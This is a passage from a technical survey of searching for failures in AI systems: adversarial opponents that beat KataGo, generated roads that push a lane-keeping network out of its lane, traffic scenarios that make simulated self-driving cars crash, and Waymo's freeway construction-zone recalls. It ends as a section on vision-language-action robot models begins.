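### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Another way to find failures is to train an opponent instead of changing the starting position. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

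Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

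Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. As in the football study, a player that is weaker overall beats a stronger one by reaching situations that the stronger player handles badly. But the adversary has to reach those situations through legal moves from an empty board, so they can certainly occur in a game. Human experts have learned to reproduce the ring attack without a computer's help.

The drawback is a lack of variety. Each training run produced one main exploit, and Wang and colleagues found the second only after blocking the first. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries defeated all of them. One defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. A new adversary then won 81% of games against the final KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 5% of the computation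 used to train that version.

Most of the reliable attacks Tseng and colleagues found were again variants of the ring. One exception led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games against a version from December 2023. Tseng and colleagues name the lack of diversity in training as one of two main gaps in current defences. MADRID's archive is varied by design because it has to fill every part of the pitch, but play might never reach the positions it contains.

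### Searching for both opponents at once

More recent work applies quality-diversity search to the opponents themselves. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, object that earlier methods, including the football study, hold one side fixed and so find only the strategies that work against that side. Their algorithm, GAME, alternates between the two:

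1. Draw a set of random strategies for the blue team.
2. Search for varied red strategies that beat them, with a separate archive for each blue opponent.
3. Select a varied set of strong red strategies and keep them fixed.
4. Search for blue strategies that beat these, and continue to alternate.

In a battle game, GAME ran for 20 rounds with 100 opponents per round. It doesn't need hand-chosen measures, because an image-recognition network turns video frames of each battle into numbers and the archive keeps battles that look different. In one of three runs, the share of red strategies that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of blue strategies that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. The other two runs showed no such arms race. In two other games, GAME found stronger strategies than a one-sided search but covered less of the archive.

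When both sides are changing, a high score may only mean that the opponent was weak. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) therefore use a tournament to choose the next round's opponents. Each elite plays all the current opponents, which are then ranked by how well the elite did against them. Suppose one cat in a chasing game does best against mouse A and worst against mouse C, while another cat does the reverse. The two cats pose different challenges, even if they look alike on video. The method groups elites with similar rankings and takes the one with the best average result from each group.

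They tested this on three games: *Pong*, a cat-and-mouse game, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. Each method had 20 runs and the same total number of simulations. In cat-and-mouse, the best cat won 57% of its games with the new way of selecting opponents, 42% with GAME's original selection by appearance, and 40% with random selection. The original selection was not significantly better than random selection.

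Anne and colleagues also propose six measurements for sets of competing strategies. Three describe the best single strategy: its win rate, its Elo rating (which gives more credit for beating strong opponents) and its worst result. The other three describe the whole set: how many kinds of challenge it covers, how well the set's best answer does against the most difficult opponent, and how many opponents it takes to beat every member of the set at least once.

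The results for the cats show why a tester needs both kinds. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is a win. With tournament selection, the most robust cat scored only 0.40 against its most difficult mouse, so no single cat could beat every mouse. But for every mouse, the set contained a cat that scored at least 0.81. Both figures are medians over the 20 runs. With the original selection, the second figure was 0.47, so at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set. In each game, three or fewer opponents were typically enough to beat every member of a set, so these games probably have few distinct winning strategies.

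Someone testing a finished program like TiZero deliberately holds it fixed, because they want to know about that program as it is. A varied set of opponents could still improve the test. Nearly all of MADRID's reference policies came from TiZero's training run and may share its weaknesses. If none of them does better than TiZero from a certain position, the estimated regret there is zero or less, however badly TiZero plays.

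## Generated roads that make a driving network leave its lane

Some systems that keep a car in its lane use a neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to generate roads on which such a network drives out of its lane. Like TiZero, the network has no written rules to inspect for the cause of a failure, so *DeepHyperion* sorted the failures by properties that people can recognise, such as how sharp the curves are and how much the steering varies.

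The network uses DAVE-2, a design that NVIDIA published in 2016, and it learned by imitating the autopilot of the BeamNG driving simulator. The autopilot, which has access to the exact shape of the road, drove on 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour. The network learned to predict the autopilot's steering angle from the camera images. All the tests took place in the same simulator.

### From control points to a road

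Every test road is flat, with two lanes of fixed width and grass on both sides. The weather is clear and there is no other traffic. The car has to stay in the right-hand lane. Only the shape of the road varies, and ten control points define it. The first point is always in the same place, and in the starting roads each later point is 25 metres from the previous one. A Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve through given points, joins the control points to form the road's centre line.

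To mutate a road, the program shifts control points by small random amounts, which changes the bends near them. The new road has to meet three conditions:

- It starts and ends at different points.
- It fits inside a square of fixed size.
- It doesn't cross itself.

If a mutant breaks one of these conditions, the program keeps mutating the same parent until it gets a valid road. Unlike the kitchens, the roads don't need a repair program, because a small change to a valid road is likely enough to produce another valid one.

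None of the three conditions limits how tight a curve can be, so some roads where the network fails might be too difficult for any driver. A tester could check by letting the autopilot drive the same road. If the autopilot stays in the lane, better driving was possible. Regret measured the same kind of room for improvement in the football study.

The objective depends on how close the car comes to the edge of its lane:

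margin = the smallest value of (w/2 − d) during the drive

Here w is the width of the lane and d is the distance between the car's centre of mass and the middle of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays up to 1.7 metres from the middle has a margin of 0.3 metres. At 2.3 metres, the margin is −0.3 metres and the road counts as a failure, with more than half of the car outside the lane. The search favours smaller margins, so near misses score better than safe drives.

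### Turning people's descriptions into measures

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the road measures by open coding, in which people label examples in their own words and then agree on common labels. The four researchers did the labelling themselves, starting with a pilot on 40 random roads. Each researcher viewed 20 roads from above, named the differences they noticed and rated every road on them, so two people rated each road. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on three properties: smoothness, complexity and orientation. The two ratings of a road differed by at most one point in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the property. The researchers then rated another 400 roads.

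For each property, they then wrote candidate formulas and kept the one that correlated best with the ratings. They took the two driving measures from earlier research on self-driving quality.

| Measure | How the program computes it | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the road | radius of the tightest curve | 0.58 |
| Complexity of the road | number of changes of direction by more than 5° | 0.63 |
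| Orientation of the road | number of compass sectors, each 10° wide, that the road points towards | 0.66 |
| Steering variation | standard deviation of the steering angle | not rated |
| Lateral position | average position of the car between the middle and the edge of the lane | not rated |

The correlations are moderate, with each formula accounting for only 34% to 44% of the variation in the ratings (the squared correlation). The procedure can also rule out a measure. When Zohdinasab and colleagues applied it to a second network, which recognises handwritten digits, they dropped the smoothness of the digits because the raters often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings.

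The road measures depend only on the control points, so a tester can find a road's cell before simulating it. The driving measures require a simulation and also depend on the network, so the same road can land in a different cell when another network drives it.

Measures of how the car drives can also overlap with the objective. Lateral position is the average of a distance over the drive, and the worst value of that same distance determines whether the car has failed. A car that spends most of the drive near the edge of its lane is more likely to leave the lane, whatever the road looks like.

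### What ten hours of searching found

Each search ran for ten hours because a single simulated drive can take minutes. It generated 40 random roads and started from the 24 that differed most from one another. Zohdinasab and colleagues tried five pairs of measures, with ten runs for each. They compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus, a tool from 2020 that searches for pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other.

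With lateral position and steering variation as measures, DeepHyperion filled about 112 cells per run, and 53 of them contained a failure. DeepJanus found failures in 5 cells of the same map. With the other pairs of measures, DeepHyperion found failures in at least 10.5 cells on average. In total, it produced between 140 and 213 failing roads per run, compared with 5 for DeepJanus.

Part of this gap came from the counting method, because DeepJanus returns only a small selection of the roads it generates. In a follow-up study, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) also counted the roads that DeepJanus had discarded. Under this count, an improved version of DeepHyperion still filled more cells overall than DeepJanus, but it found failures in significantly more cells for only one of three pairs of measures.

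### Reading a map of failure rates

The elites alone don't show how common failures are. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore used all the roads that the search had generated, including the discarded ones, to calculate a failure rate for each cell:

failure rate = failing roads generated in the cell / all roads generated in the cell

A rate based on a few roads is unreliable, so they highlighted a cell only if its rate was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. If 9 out of 10 roads fail, the rate is 0.9, but the 95% interval starts at about 0.60, so the cell isn't highlighted. If 18 out of 20 fail, the rate is the same but the interval starts at 0.70, so the cell is highlighted.

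The map of lateral position and steering variation has a clear region of high failure rates where the car drove close to the edge of the lane and its steering varied a lot. In the follow-up study's version of this map, cells with the same steering variation have different outcomes depending on lateral position. Frequent steering, which a winding road requires, is therefore not a sign of failure by itself.

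The map of the two road measures, number of turns and tightest curve, has no region of high failure rates. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that driving measures may be better at characterising the conditions for failure. But the driving measures' overlap with the objective could also explain the difference, since saying that the car drives near the edge partly restates the failure. It also doesn't tell a developer which roads to avoid. The map of road measures suggests that the number of turns and the tightest curve are not enough to predict a failure, and that something else about the road matters, perhaps the order of the curves.

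The failure rates are for roads that the search generated by mutating elites. The search had kept those elites for their small margins, so random roads with the same measures would probably fail less often.

### Favouring parents with successful offspring

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, changes how the search picks the elite to mutate. CS stands for contribution score:

contribution score = offspring that entered the archive / times the elite was selected

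An elite that the search has picked four times, with one successful mutant, scores 0.25. An elite that it has never picked scores 1, so the search soon picks new elites. In half of the iterations, the search ranks the elites by this score and favours those at the top, and in the rest it picks uniformly, as in standard MAP-Elites. With the settings used, a ranked iteration is 1.5 times as likely to pick the highest-ranked elite as an average one, and half as likely to pick the lowest-ranked. The preference is mild overall, because these factors become 1.25 and 0.75 over all iterations.

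Zohdinasab and colleagues also capped the objective by counting every margin below −0.1 as −0.1. Once a cell holds a failure at the cap, no later road can replace it. Elites can then get credit mainly for filling empty cells or turning near misses into failures, and the search doesn't spend time making known failures more extreme.

A third change replaced the radius of the tightest curve with its inverse, the curvature, which gives more of the scale to the sharp curves that cause trouble. Two gentle curves with radii of 100 and 50 metres differ by 50 metres, while two sharp curves with radii of 10 and 5 metres differ by only 5. The curvatures are 0.01 and 0.02 per metre for the gentle curves, and 0.1 and 0.2 per metre for the sharp ones.

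The gains on the driving task were modest. With a newly trained network and three pairs of measures, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion for two pairs and filled significantly more cells for the third. The study's largest efficiency gain, 65%, was on the digit network, possibly because a digit takes milliseconds to test, so the search can gather much more information about each parent. The benefit probably also depends on the problem, since Calamita and colleagues found no such gain with their walking robot.

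Zohdinasab and colleagues also compared the failures with the roads the network had trained on. The table shows the average number of cells in which DeepHyperion-CS found new failures.

| Measures | Cells without training roads | Cells where the network had handled the training roads |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Lateral position and number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
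| Steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

Most of the failures were in map cells that the training roads had not covered, so gaps in the training data are a plausible cause. But these gaps can't explain all of the failures, because almost half of the new failures in the second map were in cells that the training roads had covered. Adding the generated roads to the training data might help, but the researchers did not test this by retraining the driving network.

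### From generating roads to selecting them

Several other tools for testing driving networks preceded DeepHyperion. Some altered the camera images or tried to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. These methods can expose failures but don't describe them in terms a developer can use. AsFault, from 2019, used a genetic algorithm to generate roads that make a car leave its lane. It found almost no failures in the follow-up comparison, perhaps because it suits longer roads and higher speeds. A series of competitions later produced other road generators, including Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen.

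*Elite Lanes* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to generate small road networks and reports a wider spread of features, such as the number of crossings, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm produced. But testers now have large collections of roads and can't simulate all of them each time the software changes. The five tools in the competition described in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) select tests from existing roads. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) treats the road as a sequence and trains a network to predict whether the car will leave its lane.

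*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,122 roads from Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen, half of which had made BeamNG's own lane-keeping system leave the lane. From 200 features of the road and the driving, the study selected the ten that best separated failures from successes, five of the road and five of the driving. Road length correlated most strongly with the outcome (0.71 in absolute value). Classifiers that used both kinds of feature predicted failures better than those that used only one kind.

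Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues present this as a way to predict outcomes without running the tests, but a tester can't know the driving features of a new road until the car has driven it. Only the road features are available for choosing which new roads to simulate. Some driving features may even record the failure itself. For example, the car's maximum elevation relative to the road could change because the car has left the asphalt.

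### Do the failures occur in other simulators?

A failure in BeamNG could come from its physics or graphics, or from a delay between the simulator and the network. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a 70-metre road with three curves. The same network stays in its lane on this road in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in BeamNG and in Donkey, a simulator for small self-driving cars.

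They tested three networks: DAVE-2, a vision transformer, and a network that also receives a planned path. All three had trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics alone are unlikely to explain such disagreements. The researchers sorted the failing roads into a map of curvature and number of turns, much like DeepHyperion's, and picked up to three from each cell. They ran each road five times in every simulator the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time.

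On average, 47% of the failures from searches in a single simulator were valid. Sorokin and colleagues' method, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car strays far from the middle of the lane in both, by similar amounts. Its failures were valid in 70% of cases, compared with 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the roads. Failures from the two-simulator methods had to be confirmed in only one more simulator, while those from a single simulator had to be confirmed in two, so some of the improvement comes from how the methods were compared.

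The best pair of simulators depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for the vision transformer, but only 25% for the third network. For that network, BeamNG and Udacity worked best, at 80%. Using a second simulator didn't always produce more valid failures. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many as the best pair, but it also found many invalid ones that a tester would have to sort out.

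### Do they occur on a physical car?

Simulators can give similar results that still differ from reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small physical car with a simulated copy on indoor tracks with obstacles. The two driving systems were a DAVE-2 network and a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. In a mixed-reality test, the physical car drove while software inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data.

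On an easy track with obstacles on the straights, neither system failed in any kind of test. The table gives the number of failed runs (collisions or lane departures) in the three cases where simulation and reality differed.

| System and track | Simulation | Physical car | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, obstacles on and just after a curve | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a curve | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
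| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, with a 45% smaller turning radius in left turns. But Lambertenghi and colleagues found that differences in sensor data mattered more. When they gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the physical car. Its failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator's perfect sensor data had hidden.

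The network in this study was trained on real camera images, so the simulated images were unfamiliar to it, which may explain its five false failures. DeepHyperion's network was trained on simulated images, so images of a real road would be unfamiliar to it. The study also used only a few hand-designed tracks, so these counts don't show what share of generated failures would also occur with a full-sized car.

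Repeating the generated failures on a physical car would show which ones happen only in simulation, but it would not reveal failures that the simulator had missed. In the unfamiliar room, the simulated car finished every run, while the physical car left the lane after covering 37% of the track on average.

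## Traffic scenarios that make a self-driving car crash

In the lane-keeping tests, the car drove on an empty road, but in traffic it also has to cope with other drivers. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) searched for ways one nearby vehicle could cause a collision with a self-driving car. It started from recordings of real traffic and changed only that vehicle's driving, within fixed limits, to keep the scenarios realistic.

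### Changing how one driver drives

The recordings come from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives, and each scene lasts 15 seconds. CaDRE turns a scene into a test scenario in four steps:

1. Pick a vehicle to alter. Huang and colleagues took the five vehicles with the smallest average distance to the tested car and ran a separate search for each.
2. Work out its driver's inputs. From the recorded positions, headings and speeds, the program calculates the acceleration and steering angle at every time step. It uses the kinematic bicycle model, a set of equations that treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel.
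3. Add a perturbation to every input, of at most 2 metres per second squared for the acceleration and 22.5° for the steering angle, in either direction.
4. Start the vehicle from its recorded position, calculate its new path from the altered inputs and simulate the scene.

The perturbations are the scenario parameters, two for each time step. A 15-second scene at ten steps per second, for example, would have 300 parameters, compared with nine or eleven for the joystick arm.

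The limits apply to each step separately, so changes in the same direction add up. A driver who accelerates by 2 m/s² more than in the recording is t² metres ahead of the recorded position after t seconds, which is 9 metres after 3 seconds and 225 metres after 15. The steering limit is also loose. At a constant angle of 22.5°, a car with axles 3 metres apart drives in a circle with a radius of only 3 / tan 22.5° ≈ 7.2 metres. The simulator also ignores lanes and barriers. Although the scenarios begin in real traffic and respect the basic mechanics of a car, the altered vehicle can therefore drive in ways that hardly any real driver would.

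### Scoring and sorting the collisions

The objective f depends on what the altered car hits:

- f = 1 if it hits the tested car
- f = 0 if it hits a different vehicle
- f = e^(−d) if it hits nothing, where d is the smallest distance between it and the tested car in metres

The last case rewards near misses, which leads the search towards collisions. The score is 0.007 at 5 metres and 0.14 at 2 metres, and any collision scores 1, whether it is a scrape or a high-speed crash. If d is the distance between the cars' centres, 2 metres is about as close as two cars can get without touching, so the score jumps from roughly 0.14 to 1 on contact.

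Huang and colleagues used three measures:

- Steering change is the average size of the steering perturbation up to the impact.
- Impact time is the time of the impact divided by the length of the scene.
- Impact angle is the direction of the altered car as seen from the tested car, with 0° straight ahead.

If the cars don't collide, the program uses the moment when they are closest. The archive has 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 cells and f is at most 1, so the highest possible QD-score is 4,000.

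The search algorithm is CMA-ME, which often has to restart here because collisions with the tested car, like the robot arms' timeouts, all get the same score. A restart among cells that are already full of collisions will probably achieve little. Huang and colleagues therefore added a rule called occupancy-aware restart, which favours elites next to empty cells:

1. For each elite, calculate r, the share of its neighbouring cells that are empty.
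2. Give the elite a weight of e^(r/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive number that the tester sets.
3. Divide the weight by the sum of all the weights to get the probability of restarting from that elite.

Suppose one elite has 80% of its neighbouring cells empty and another has 20%. With τ = 0.2, the first elite's weight is e³ ≈ 20 times the second's, so the search restarts from the first about 95% of the time. With τ = 1, this falls to 65%. With a very high τ, the search is equally likely to restart from either, as in ordinary CMA-ME.

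### Three situations from real traffic

The experiments used one recording each of an unprotected cross-turn (a turn across traffic that no signal is holding back), a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. Huang and colleagues compared CaDRE with random search, CMA-ES and three reinforcement-learning methods. These three were REINFORCE, which trains 36 candidate solutions in parallel; SVPG, which does the same but pushes them to differ; and GOOSE, which bends a smooth path by moving its control points. Each method was allowed to simulate the same number of scenarios. The table shows coverage and QD-score, averaged over the five altered vehicles.

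| Search | Cross-turn | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0%, 285 | 16.2%, 209 | 18.8%, 320 |
| CMA-ES | 18.2%, 489 | 16.3%, 347 | 22.8%, 502 |
| GOOSE | 27.9%, 429 | 25.7%, 443 | 14.1%, 325 |
| REINFORCE | 21.0%, 551 | 24.3%, 472 | 28.6%, 731 |
| SVPG | 21.9%, 553 | 26.5%, 437 | 29.0%, 665 |
| CaDRE | 56.5%, 1,884 | 54.1%, 1,375 | 54.2%, 1,699 |

CaDRE filled about twice as many cells as the next-best method in each situation.

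The distortion in the joystick study probably affected random search here too, and more strongly. If each steering perturbation is uniform between −22.5° and 22.5°, its average size is 11.25°, and the standard deviation of that average over 150 steps is only about 0.5°. Unless the impact comes very early, nearly all random scenarios then fall in the middle fifth of the scale for steering change, so random search can fill little more than a fifth of the archive.

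None of the other methods tries to fill an archive, so the table mainly shows the benefit of quality-diversity search in general. The restart rule contributed much less. When Huang and colleagues ran the search with ordinary restarts in the lane-change scene, the QD-score averaged 1,288, compared with 1,375 with the new rule. Most of the lead over REINFORCE, which scored 472, therefore comes from CMA-ME itself. At a different temperature, the new restart rule brought no average gain. It raised the score by 33% for the vehicle that was hardest to turn into a threat, but lowered it for two of the other four.

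The elites' average objective was 0.83 in the cross-turn, 0.63 in the lane change and 0.79 in the U-turn. If near misses score at most 0.14, roughly 80%, 60% and 77% of the filled cells, respectively, contain a collision with the tested car. In one cross-turn scenario, the altered car steered slightly off its recorded path and hit the tested car's right side. In another, it overtook on the left and hit the left side. The search found hardly any early collisions from the front in the cross-turn, probably because no other vehicle started near the front of the tested car.

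### Could the tested car have avoided the collisions?

The tested car followed its recorded path until another vehicle came within 5 metres and within 45° of straight ahead. It then braked at 7 m/s² and steered away by up to 22.5°. It was not a commercial self-driving system.

This rule reacts too late at normal city speeds. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards a stopped vehicle. It needs 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres to stop. If it starts braking 5 metres away and doesn't manage to steer around the obstacle, it hits at

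√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 5) ≈ 11.1 m/s,

which is 40 km/h. Below about 30 km/h it could stop in time. A driver who looked further ahead would have started braking earlier, so a better driving policy could avoid many collisions of this kind.

The rule also ignores three quarters of the directions from which a vehicle can approach. A driver can avoid some collisions from the side or from behind, for example by speeding up or moving over, but can't avoid a car that swerves into their door at the last moment. The objective scores both kinds as 1, and Huang and colleagues didn't separate them, so their results show that the search finds varied collisions but not how many a good driver would have prevented.

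A tester could check whether a crash was avoidable by replaying the elites with a stronger driving policy instead of the tested one. If the stronger policy avoids a collision, the scenario has positive regret, as in the football study. CaDRE could also maximise regret directly. Without either step, a tester can still sort the crashes roughly by their measures, because a late impact from the front usually leaves more time to react than an early one from behind.

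### Making realism part of the score

CaDRE limits each change and accepts any path within those limits. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) instead includes realism in the score that the search maximises. The score is the sum of three terms: a reward for a collision, with a bonus if it differs from earlier ones; a penalty for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and drifting out of the lane; and a penalty based on how little time or braking distance the cars leave each other.

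The search controls one car in simulated traffic on streets from four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong. It builds a tree of possible sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates how each might continue, and records the average score Q of each action. The other vehicles follow a standard traffic model and react to the car, whereas in CaDRE they repeat their recorded movements.

While exploring, the search picks the action with the highest value of

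Q + C·√(ln N / n)

where n is how often it has tried the action, N is how often it has reached that point in the tree, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried. Deep in the tree or after enough visits, the search subtracts the term instead of adding it, and so prefers actions that have scored well reliably. Compared with adding the term throughout, this roughly halved the penalty for harsh acceleration and braking.

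The search found collisions more often with the realism penalties. In 2,000 runs, it caused a collision in 85% of runs with the penalties and in 75.6% without them, and the number of new collisions per run rose from 381 to 428. The car used all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres about equally often without the penalties, but mostly braked hard with them. Li and colleagues consider this more realistic because drivers in an emergency usually brake and seldom accelerate towards another vehicle.

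This is only partial evidence of realism. Drivers normally brake hard for a reason, but the score doesn't require one. Li and colleagues chose the streets using Hong Kong's collision records but didn't check whether the generated collisions resemble the recorded ones. The experiment also didn't test a self-driving system, since the vehicles that reacted were ordinary simulated traffic.

### Two other ways to get varied failures

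*EvoDriver* (2026) uses novelty search, the forerunner of quality-diversity search, and rewards only new behaviour, not collisions. Each candidate is a behaviour tree, a small program of branching conditions and actions that drives another car. The search favours trees that make the tested car respond differently from before. Demonstrations include a merge lane and an intersection where the roads meet at an angle.

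Because the other driver is a program, it can react to the tested car, while CaDRE's altered vehicle follows a fixed list of inputs. Novelty search can also find odd behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as braking for no reason, which earns little or no reward under CaDRE's objective. But novelty search doesn't reward making a mild failure worse, so a tester learns less about how bad each kind of failure can get.

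Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, look for variety in both the scenario parameters and the tested agent's behaviour. They divide the range of every parameter into intervals, which cuts the space of possible scenarios into boxes. For each box, the program records the number of tests and the share that were critical, meaning that the agent failed or ran out of time. It then switches between two modes:

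- As long as recent tests keep producing enough critical scenarios, it makes small changes to stored scenarios, and prefers those whose outcomes are most sensitive to such changes.
- When the share of critical scenarios drops below a threshold, it moves to boxes that it hasn't tested. With the best setting, it looks next to the boxes with the highest share of failures 80% of the time and chooses any untested box otherwise.

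After each test, the program stores the scenario for further changes if the agent did worse than in the parent scenario, or if the agent's path is unlikely under a statistical model of all earlier paths.

Chu and colleagues compared DiCriTest with MDPFuzz, an earlier testing tool, on five agents.

| Agent | Additional critical scenarios |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 22% |
| Team of agents navigating a shared space | 31% |
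| Two-legged walking robot | 20% |
| Driving network trained by reinforcement learning | 183% |
| Driving network trained by imitation | 25% |

The average gain is 56%, but it falls to 24% when the first driving network is excluded. The 2026 journal version by Chu, Yue and colleagues reports a higher average of 71%, also over five agents. Such an average is a weak basis for predicting the gain on a new driving system, particularly as each of the two driving networks had only 600 tests.

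A higher count can also include many near-copies of the same failure, which would not raise a QD-score. For the reinforcement-learning network, DiCriTest's critical scenarios came from 42 boxes and MDPFuzz's from 9, but the car's paths were more alike in DiCriTest's scenarios. Chu and colleagues suggest that the same failure occurs in different parts of the parameter space. For the imitation network, DiCriTest's scenarios came from 67 boxes, compared with 14 for MDPFuzz, and the paths also differed more.

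Dividing the parameter space into boxes works only if there are few parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each already give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, boxes. With CaDRE's hundreds of parameters, almost every scenario would be in its own box. CaDRE avoids this by sorting scenarios by three measures, however many parameters they have.

### Building scenario templates from crash records

All these searches vary numbers within a fixed scenario template, which sets things like the type of road and the kinds of objects on it. In CaDRE the template is the recording. The search can make a driver swerve, but it can't add a pedestrian, a traffic cone or a closed lane. Official crash tests have the same restriction. For example, when Euro NCAP tests a car approaching another that brakes, testers vary the speeds of the two cars but not their surroundings.

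In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) take templates from crash reports that companies file with the US road safety regulator. Of the 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles they started with, 1,911 had a readable description. They kept only the 235 of these in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. This filter removed almost 88% of the crashes that had a readable description.

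Each template combines the type of road, the movement of each vehicle and whether there was a work zone. The records contained 14 such combinations. In 104 of the 235 crashes, both vehicles were going straight at an intersection without a work zone. Only 9 crashes happened in work zones.

Parashar and Fan sorted the crashes into 20 groups by template and description and generated one scenario for each. Three of the 20 groups involved work zones, or 15%, although work zones made up only 4% of the crashes. Grouping therefore gives rare situations more weight, much as an archive gives every cell the same weight. A language model, GPT-5.2, then did three jobs for each group:

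1. It wrote a new description of a similar crash that the simulator could reproduce.
2. It turned the description into settings such as the vehicles' speeds, their starting positions and any cones.
3. If the first simulation didn't end in a collision, it changed the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their templates completely. The third step reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it.

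The tested policy was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. It kept a safe distance from crossing vehicles, though it sometimes braked early and repeatedly when the other car was still far away. It often hit cones, and Parashar and Fan report that it reacted less to small obstacles than to vehicles. The four scenarios with cones on the road were the only ones that ended in a collision before any adjustment. One of these was not supposed to have a work zone, but the language model had added a line of cones to its description.

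Parashar and Fan also tried to leave out collisions that the tested car couldn't prevent. They told the language model not to write scenarios in which another vehicle hits the car from behind or two cars collide head-on. This is simpler than measuring regret but less accurate, since a careful driver can avoid some head-on collisions but not every side collision.

Parashar and Fan used a single round of adjustments for each scenario and propose combining their templates with existing search methods. For example, a quality-diversity search could vary the positions of the cones in a work-zone template, with the width of the remaining lane as a measure.

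### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, have also had trouble with work zones. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

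CaDRE could not have found this failure. Its scenarios contain no signs, cones or barriers, so they can't include a closed lane. Its objective also measures only collisions and the distance to one other vehicle, so a car that drove through an empty construction zone would score close to zero. To find this failure, a search would need lane closures among its scenario parameters and an objective that counts entering a closed lane, for example the distance the car drives past the first cone.

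Crash records might not have supplied the template either, because an incident without a collision doesn't produce a crash report. Testers would also need other records, such as near-miss reports, police reports and recalls.

Knowing about a type of failure is also not enough to prevent it. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June after at least 13 entries into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some of those cars had driven past signs saying that a ramp was closed, according to CBS News's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company therefore knew about the problem five months before the November incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless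 vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

Lane closures differ in cone spacing, sign position, lighting and whether other cars block the view, so a fix that works for the closures in past incidents may fail for others. Once the simulator can generate closures, a quality-diversity search could use cone spacing and the distance from the first sign to the closure as its measures. The archive would then show which layouts still lead the car into the closed lane after a software update.

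## Scenes and instructions that make general-purpose robot models fail

The systems in the earlier cases each did one job, such as steering a car or stamping packages. A vision-language-action model can do many jobs, and the user chooses one with a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". The model can therefore fail because of the scene or the wording. Two 2026 methods from the laboratory behind the joystick and kitchen studies search for these failures. Q-DIG keeps the scene fixed and looks for instructions that make the model fail, while Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and looks for scenes that do. Both then use what they find to train the model further.

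### From pictures and words to movements

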